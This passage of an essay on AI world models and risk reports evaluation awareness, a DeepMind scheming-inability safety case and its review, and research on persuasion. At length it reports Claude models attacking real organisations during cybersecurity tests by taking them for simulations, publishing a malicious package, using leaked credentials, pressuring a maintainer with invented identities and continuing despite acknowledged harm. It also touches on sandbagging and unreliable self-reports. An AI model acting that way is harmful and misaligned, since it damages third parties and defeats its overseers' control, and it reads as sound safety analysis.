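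Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make such mistakes more common. In the safety tests they studied, one model invents a situation and plays both the user and the computer for the model under test. When four models compared these transcripts with real conversations, they picked the invented one as more realistic in only 1% to 14% of pairs. The researchers then had a copy of the tested model criticise each step before the test continued, and the range rose to 6% to 26%. The models still usually spotted the fake, though the researchers had told them to look for one.

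### What models mention and what they represent

Asking a model directly probably gives an upper limit on what it would detect unprompted, while counting its spontaneous remarks gives a lower limit. *EvalDetectBench* reports that in 2024 Claude 3 Opus wrote, in the middle of a task, that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to see if it was paying attention. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report Anthropic published with the model), the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that do not write out their reasoning make such remarks less than 1% of the time, perhaps only because they have nowhere to write them.

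Researchers have therefore looked at activations too. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *EvalDetectBench* also cites several experiments, including one in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which changing test-related activations changed how safely a model behaved. Even so, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

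### Real companies taken for part of an exercise

Test designers mostly worry that a model will recognise a test, but a model can also mistake real systems for part of a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models made this mistake and entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents in July 2026 by searching 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment.

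The models had been playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. In its prompts, Anthropic told them they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

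Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs, it recognised that the company's system was real and continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package that the fictional company's computers would install. It wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet it could see was simulated. It published the package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems.

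An unreleased research model's target machine shut down on schedule. After long deliberation, the model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It assumed neighbouring machines were targets set up for other contestants, and broke into a real company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company.

### The clues and how the models read them

According to the July report, Mythos 5 thought the internet was staged because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof of a simulation. It gave much the same reasons when Anthropic replayed part of the run and questioned it, in an exchange that the company published in September. An unfamiliar issuer is weak evidence of a fake website, because the model's knowledge may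 be incomplete or out of date, and the date is no evidence of a simulation at all. Mythos 5 also fitted later clues to the same theory, for example by taking the security scanners that installed its package for scripted characters.

The research model's evidence was more mixed. One certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies seemed to come back too fast to have crossed the internet.

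In its September assessment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 and the research model the same clues one at a time, without the rest of the run. The table compares their interpretations with those in the original reasoning.

| | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the target | Real, but part of the exercise | Simulated | Simulated, then real |
| Clues read as real during the run | Not measured | 1% | 31% |
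| Clues read as real by a fresh copy | Not measured | 79% | 66% |
| Response | Continued | Continued | Stopped |

The research model's figures cover only the period when it was debating the question, which partly explains why it scored higher than Mythos 5 during the run.

### A faulty model or biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' mistaken picture of their environment. It had given them false information, and they had believed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew this claim because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Models' reports about their internal states have been unreliable in other experiments too. The company now thinks that Mythos 5 and the research model also showed *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing.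 In terms of Bayes' rule, a model with a mistaken picture of the world misjudges how likely a clue is to appear on a real system, while a biased model judges the same clue differently depending on what it is trying to do.

The fresh copies' answers support the charge of bias because they show the models could recognise signs of a real system. But I don't think bias explains the whole gap. The fresh copies had not read the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access, and a model that trusted it would have some reason to discount the clues. Anthropic also asked the fresh copies directly whether each clue came from a real system, while the 1% figure includes only what Mythos 5 wrote without being asked.

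A better test kept the prompt the same. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing itself to publishing the package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By action 250 of 1,881, the figure had dropped to about 15%, although the model had seen more of the real internet by then. Its answers also depended on who would read them, which should not happen if it had made an honest mistake about certificates. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic presented the question as a private note, and 13% otherwise.

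Correcting the mistake did not reliably change what Mythos 5 did, either. Anthropic edited the record at the point just before the model committed to its plan, then let it continue from there many times. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of continuations.

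These results suggest recklessness as well as bias. A model that estimates a 5% chance that it is attacking strangers has good reason to stop, even if the estimate is right. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing despite a 5% chance, the model called that number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

Anthropic also used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the descriptions indicated that something was real. The descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

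A faulty world model explains more in the case of Opus 4.7, though the error was about whether it had permission rather than whether the company was real. When asked, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. It seemed to think that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Adding a record that the business had existed for years made no difference, as expected if Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate at which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Still, Opus 4.7 had hardly ever questioned its authority, and when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no authorisation.

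The research model rarely repeated its decision to stop. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when Anthropic replaced the company's real name with a fictitious one. In another experiment, Anthropic offered the model a way to end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target, so not having this option may have helped to keep it looking for reasons to continue.

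A fourth incident, from January 2026, became known in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a software fault prevented it. The model then entered a third party's machine. It never described the setting as simulated in its reasoning, but it nearly always treated the machines as part of the exercise, so a model can be right that a machine is real and still be wrong about whose it is.

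### Practising in simulations

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it plausibly suspects that the belief in simulations comes from training, where models practise many tasks on imitation websites and applications. A model trained this way may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure, which would be another shortcut. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts, such as resetting other people's passwords, on the grounds, correct in these cases, that nothing was real. But this behaviour became rarer as training went on, so training did not simply reinforce it.

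Other training may reduce the bias. Anthropic trained a second version of Mythos 5 from the same midpoint with more exercises in respecting limits, including impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the second version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

The newer models are hard to test because a safe copy of the incident has to be a simulation. In Anthropic's imitation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of the setting was fake. The newer models may be better at recognising when harm is possible, or they may only be less willing to do harm in a setting they think is fake. Anthropic found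 some evidence of both, but could not tell from these runs what the models would do on a real system they believed was real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported another case. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models with access to the open internet, so this time the connection was deliberate. Sweta Kumari summarises the findings that AISI and Anthropic published in October in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. During a test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer into accepting the code. In its reasoning, the model often treated real targets as simulated. But in AISI's follow-up experiments, it also continued after being told repeatedly that the targets were real people with no connection to the test.

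That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a flat statement mostly stopped the same model. Timing may matter. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Mythos 5 may also have disbelieved AISI, since a tester can put anything in a prompt. But disbelief cannot fully explain the result, because AISI found that the model often acknowledged that continuing could cause harm and continued anyway.

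## Whether missing or faulty models make these systems less dangerous

Mythos 5 attacked real computers partly because it mistook them for simulated ones, so a gap in its knowledge contributed to the harm. Other gaps may protect people. For example, a system that does not know who supervises it will struggle to deceive its supervisors.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways AI might cause human extinction. The first is through accident or misuse, such as when AI helps a malicious person with a biological weapon. In the second, a system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists correction. The distinction also applies to smaller disasters, and it matters here because a system needs to know far more to outwit people than to cause an accident.

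### Limits as protection

Searle applied his view of computers to their dangers when he reviewed *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more intelligent than people. The argument of Searle (2014), in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that sets out to destroy people must have real beliefs, desires and motives.
2. Nothing has real motives without consciousness.
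3. Computers are not conscious.
4. Therefore no computer will set out, on its own, to destroy people.

Searle allowed that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognised, so his conclusion applies only to machines that act from their own motives. His premises also leave open how well an unconscious machine could predict people and make plans. The protection he describes does not depend on any gap in a machine's models that a probe or behavioural test could find.

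The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023), in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, bases his argument on abilities that AI systems lack. He considers a system that shuts down mobile networks and traffic lights so that its user can get a table at a popular restaurant. The system would have to choose a series of subordinate goals, plan how to achieve them and control the infrastructure. Existing systems, he wrote, carried out specific tasks and had neither the judgement nor the access to do this.

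A system cannot cause a catastrophe that requires abilities it lacks. But the premise that these systems lack such abilities describes those of 2023, before Claude models broke into real organisations during tests. Limits on access could last longer than limits on ability because people decide what to connect a system to, though they can connect one by mistake, as happened in those tests.

### Safety from failed tests

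Engineers have formalized the argument from limits as a kind of *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. An *inability* case like this is attractive because it doesn't require proof that the model's aims are good, which is much harder to show.

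Let H stand for severe harm through scheming, S for stealth as good as that of the most skilled people, and A for basic situational awareness. The argument is

H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

The argument is that such harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, so it cannot do the harm. This reasoning is valid, so the conclusion is true if both premises are. To support the second premise, DeepMind gave the model tasks designed to require the abilities and took its poor results as evidence that it lacked them.

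Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined both premises in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind and looked for reasons to think the system unsafe.

DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers responded by citing two disasters that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over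 $460 million.

Barrett and colleagues count a financial loss as severe if a single incident costs more than $1 billion, so only the CrowdStrike failure meets their standard. Both disasters were accidents, while the safety case concerns a model that acts on purpose. The accidents still weaken the premise, because ordinary checks let through a single change that did enormous damage. A scheming model that could submit such a change would need to escape notice only once, and the change might look like an honest mistake.

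Support for the premise about missing abilities depends on how much a failed test proves. Suppose that a model without situational awareness fails a set of tests 95% of the time, and a model that has it fails 5% of the time. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a model lacks the ability should be 95% sure after it fails. If a model with the ability would fail half the time, they should be only 66% sure.

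Barrett and colleagues gave no such numbers, because they thought any estimates would be too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. The situational awareness tests were narrow, and several of the stealth tests overlapped. It was also unclear whether the tested system had the tools and stored context it might have in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, either. This is a problem for tests of situational awareness because a model with enough of it could recognise the test and fail on purpose.

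Even a correct assessment of what these systems lack could soon be out of date, because developers are working to improve some of the missing abilities. They do so because an assistant with an accurate model of its own circumstances is more useful.

The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or published it only as research. But the safety case covers only scheming. Barrett and colleagues note that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm, and a model's failure on these tests does not protect against that.

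### Accidents from a wrong picture

On a second view, gaps in a system's models change the danger from intent to accident:

1. A system can be capable enough to change things and still be wrong about part of the world.
2. When it acts on its mistake, it causes effects that nobody intended.
3. The damage grows with the number and importance of the things it controls.
4. Therefore gaps in the models of a capable system can make it more dangerous.

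In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that AI could accidentally kill many people, perhaps millions, for example if a government built it into a nuclear strike system. They think such accidents are more likely with flawed systems of limited intelligence than with a superintelligent one. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which needs only a list of the circumstances in which to explode its bombs.

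In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues more broadly that no large neural network can be safe by itself. He compares a network to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program gets 120 test sums right, we know only that those 120 entries are correct. We trust a pocket calculator because we have a simple theory of how it works, which also covers untested sums. Worden thinks no such theory is possible for a network with billions of parameters.

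This understates what testing can do. If a system gets 3,000 sums right, all drawn at random from the sums people actually need, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. But that figure applies only while the sums keep coming from the same source, which nobody can promise for a system in open use. A hostile user could look for the sums it gets wrong, as the hostile opponent did with Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks.

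Worden proposes surrounding the network with a guard that can veto its outputs. Rails similarly restrict a complicated steam locomotive, so its engineers do not have to consider how it would behave anywhere else. He wants the guard to be conventional software that engineers can analyse, and to predict how an action would affect people and society as well as objects. Such a guard would be very hard to build, and its store of facts, like Cyc's database, would always have gaps.

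A bad enough system may do little damage because nobody puts it in charge of anything, which weakens the argument from accidents. Suppose a company lets a program make 1,000 decisions a month and 10% are wrong, which gives 100 errors. A better program is wrong only 1% of the time, so the company lets it make 100,000 decisions a month, and errors rise to 1,000. Improving a system's model of the world reduces accidents only if the error rate falls faster than people hand over decisions.

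People are more likely to rely on faulty advice without checking it when the system giving it writes fluently. The models that recommended walking to the car wash, which would leave the car at home, could also write competent essays, and someone who had read those essays might not think to check the advice.

### Behaviour without understanding

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for the ability to do something well without understanding it. Applied to AI, the idea gives a third argument:

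1. The damage a system does depends on its outputs and on what they control.
2. The same outputs do the same damage whether or not the system understands them.
3. Therefore a lack of understanding does not make a system safe.

Searle denied that the computer Deep Blue literally played chess against Garry Kasparov, because it was not conscious of the game, though Kasparov still lost. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that Bostrom has in mind something like Deep Blue that rearranges the world instead of a chessboard, and that he left open whether it would be conscious.

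MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how such a system could do harm without malice. If its objective depends on only some of the quantities it can change, it will often push the others to extreme values. For instance, a program that plans delivery routes to save time may schedule no rest for the drivers if its objective doesn't include rest.

The argument answers Searle, but world models still matter. A chess program may make the same moves whether or not it is conscious, but its moves depend heavily on an accurate record of the board. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also suggests that a system with poor models of its surroundings will fail at some harmful tasks. Research on persuasion illustrates how hard it is to know in advance which tasks those are.

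### AI against debating champions

One might expect a system to need a good theory of mind to change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI model or a human who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group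 added to agreement, compared with the control group, and how many more the AI added.

| Human persuaders | Number | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

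The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasive effect, with an R² of 0.89. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants were poor at spotting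 false ones.

These results show that AI can influence people, but they do not settle whether it models their minds. Someone who hears 37 claims is more likely to hear one that appeals to them than someone who hears 12, even if the speaker chose the claims without considering the listener. But the AI may have picked its claims to suit each person, and the slowed-down AI still matched experts, who presumably tailored theirs. A direct test would be to secretly give the AI another participant's messages for part of the conversation. If it became less persuasive, it had been using what it learned about the person.

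When the team contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The participants were survey volunteers talking to strangers, so the figures may not apply to people who would rather avoid such conversations. Even so, a model's poor results on theory-of-mind tests do not show that it cannot sway people.

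### Knowing what people want

The remaining position is that better models prevent harms that come from misunderstanding but make a system more able to do harms that require understanding. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether a system that knows what people want also acts on that knowledge.

Older writing about AI risk often used the example of a literal-minded genie. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be further from its centre, and the device throws her out. A regret button does not help, because the device avoids futures in which the user presses it, and can do so by dropping a burning beam on the user first.

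The natural objection is that a really intelligent machine would know that the user wanted the mother alive. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered that the genie may know this and not care:

1. People must give a system its goals at the start, when they cannot yet state exactly what they value.
2. The system goes on pursuing those goals as it becomes more intelligent.
3. What people really meant is one more fact for it to learn, and it will act on that fact only if its goals already tell it to.
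4. Therefore understanding people does not make a system do what they want.

Telling the system to adopt the right values once it understands them doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to express that instruction as a goal too. MIRI has compared the situation to contraception. People know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

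In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values. But he says its researchers did expect it to be hard to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and hard to make a system pursue it. Nate Soares of MIRI, for instance, had described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic depiction of AI. GPT-4 generally did what people meant, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. Barnett concludes from this that writing down the function was less difficult than MIRI had thought.

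Barnett quotes Soares as saying that an AI could obviously work out human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, and that the hard part is making it care about them. Barnett replies that people can ask GPT-4 to judge an outcome and use its answer, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or give no answer.

Barnett is right about ordinary requests, and it would now be surprising if a chatbot asked to fill a cauldron flooded the room. His case is weaker when another system uses a model's moral judgements as its goal. That system would search many possible outcomes for the one the model rates best, so it would tend to find outcomes the model rates wrongly, just as an adversarial attack finds images that an accurate classifier gets wrong. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, but a model could match people on ordinary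 cases and still fail on the strange ones that such a search finds.

Bensinger's argument also has a weak point, which is its assumption that people install a goal first and the system acquires understanding later. A language model learns about people from text before developers train it to be helpful, so its goals, if it has any, may form around concepts it has already learned. This gives some hope, but no guarantee, that training can make a model act on what people mean. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 sometimes acknowledged that it might be harming real people and carried on. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, agrees that GPT-4's good conduct does not prove that systems more intelligent than people will be easy to align.

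Better knowledge could also protect people from a system that does not care about them. Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and that a superintelligent system would presumably see this and preserve humanity. On this view, a system that failed to recognise its dependence would be more dangerous. But the protection would last only as long as the dependence, which Richards and colleagues accept could end if the economy were fully automated.

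### One trading failure, four arguments

The software behind Knight Capital's loss was not a learned system, and it had no model of the traders or managers around it. Searle and Eisikovits would be right that it could not plot against them, but that did not prevent the loss.

Suppose a firm gives the same job to a language model. If the model doesn't know which managers review its trades, it will have trouble hiding bad trades from them, so this gap in its knowledge of people gives some protection against fraud. But if it wrongly believes it is trading on a practice market, that mistake may lead it to place millions of real orders without caution and lose the firm money.

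A trading model's orders affect the market in the same way whatever the model believes. The simplest safeguard is a separate program that stops trading after a fixed loss. It works against both errors and fraud without anyone having to know what the model believes, as long as the model cannot change it.

A better model of the firm's wishes could also help. A system that knew no trading firm wants to lose hundreds of millions of dollars might stop within the first minute and ask for instructions. But if its training had rewarded it for *reported* profits, the same understanding could help it conceal the losses from managers.

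The effect of missing knowledge therefore depends on whether a system needs that knowledge to cause the harm or to avoid it. The table applies this distinction to some of the harms above and to others that Barrett and colleagues list. Each entry is for a system with enough access to do the damage.

| Harm | Knowledge that matters | Effect of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly disabling safety controls | How its overseers check its work | Lowers the risk |
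| Deliberate attack on a power grid | The grid's computers and defences | Lowers the risk, though a clumsy attack may spread to other targets |
| Attack on real computers during an exercise | Which machines are real, and who owns them | Raises the risk |
| Mass outage or trading loss after a faulty change | What the change will do to a live system | Raises the risk |
| Carrying out a request too literally | What the person meant | Raises the risk |
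| Robot breaking or dropping things | Where objects tip, slide or fall | Raises the risk |
| Helping someone make a biological weapon | Biology, and the user's purpose | Lowers the risk if the gap is in biology, raises it if the system misjudges the purpose |
| Persuading large numbers of people | The subject, and perhaps each listener's beliefs | Uncertain, since a large number of claims may be enough |
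| People losing the habit of judging for themselves | None in particular | Little direct effect, since it depends on how much people delegate |
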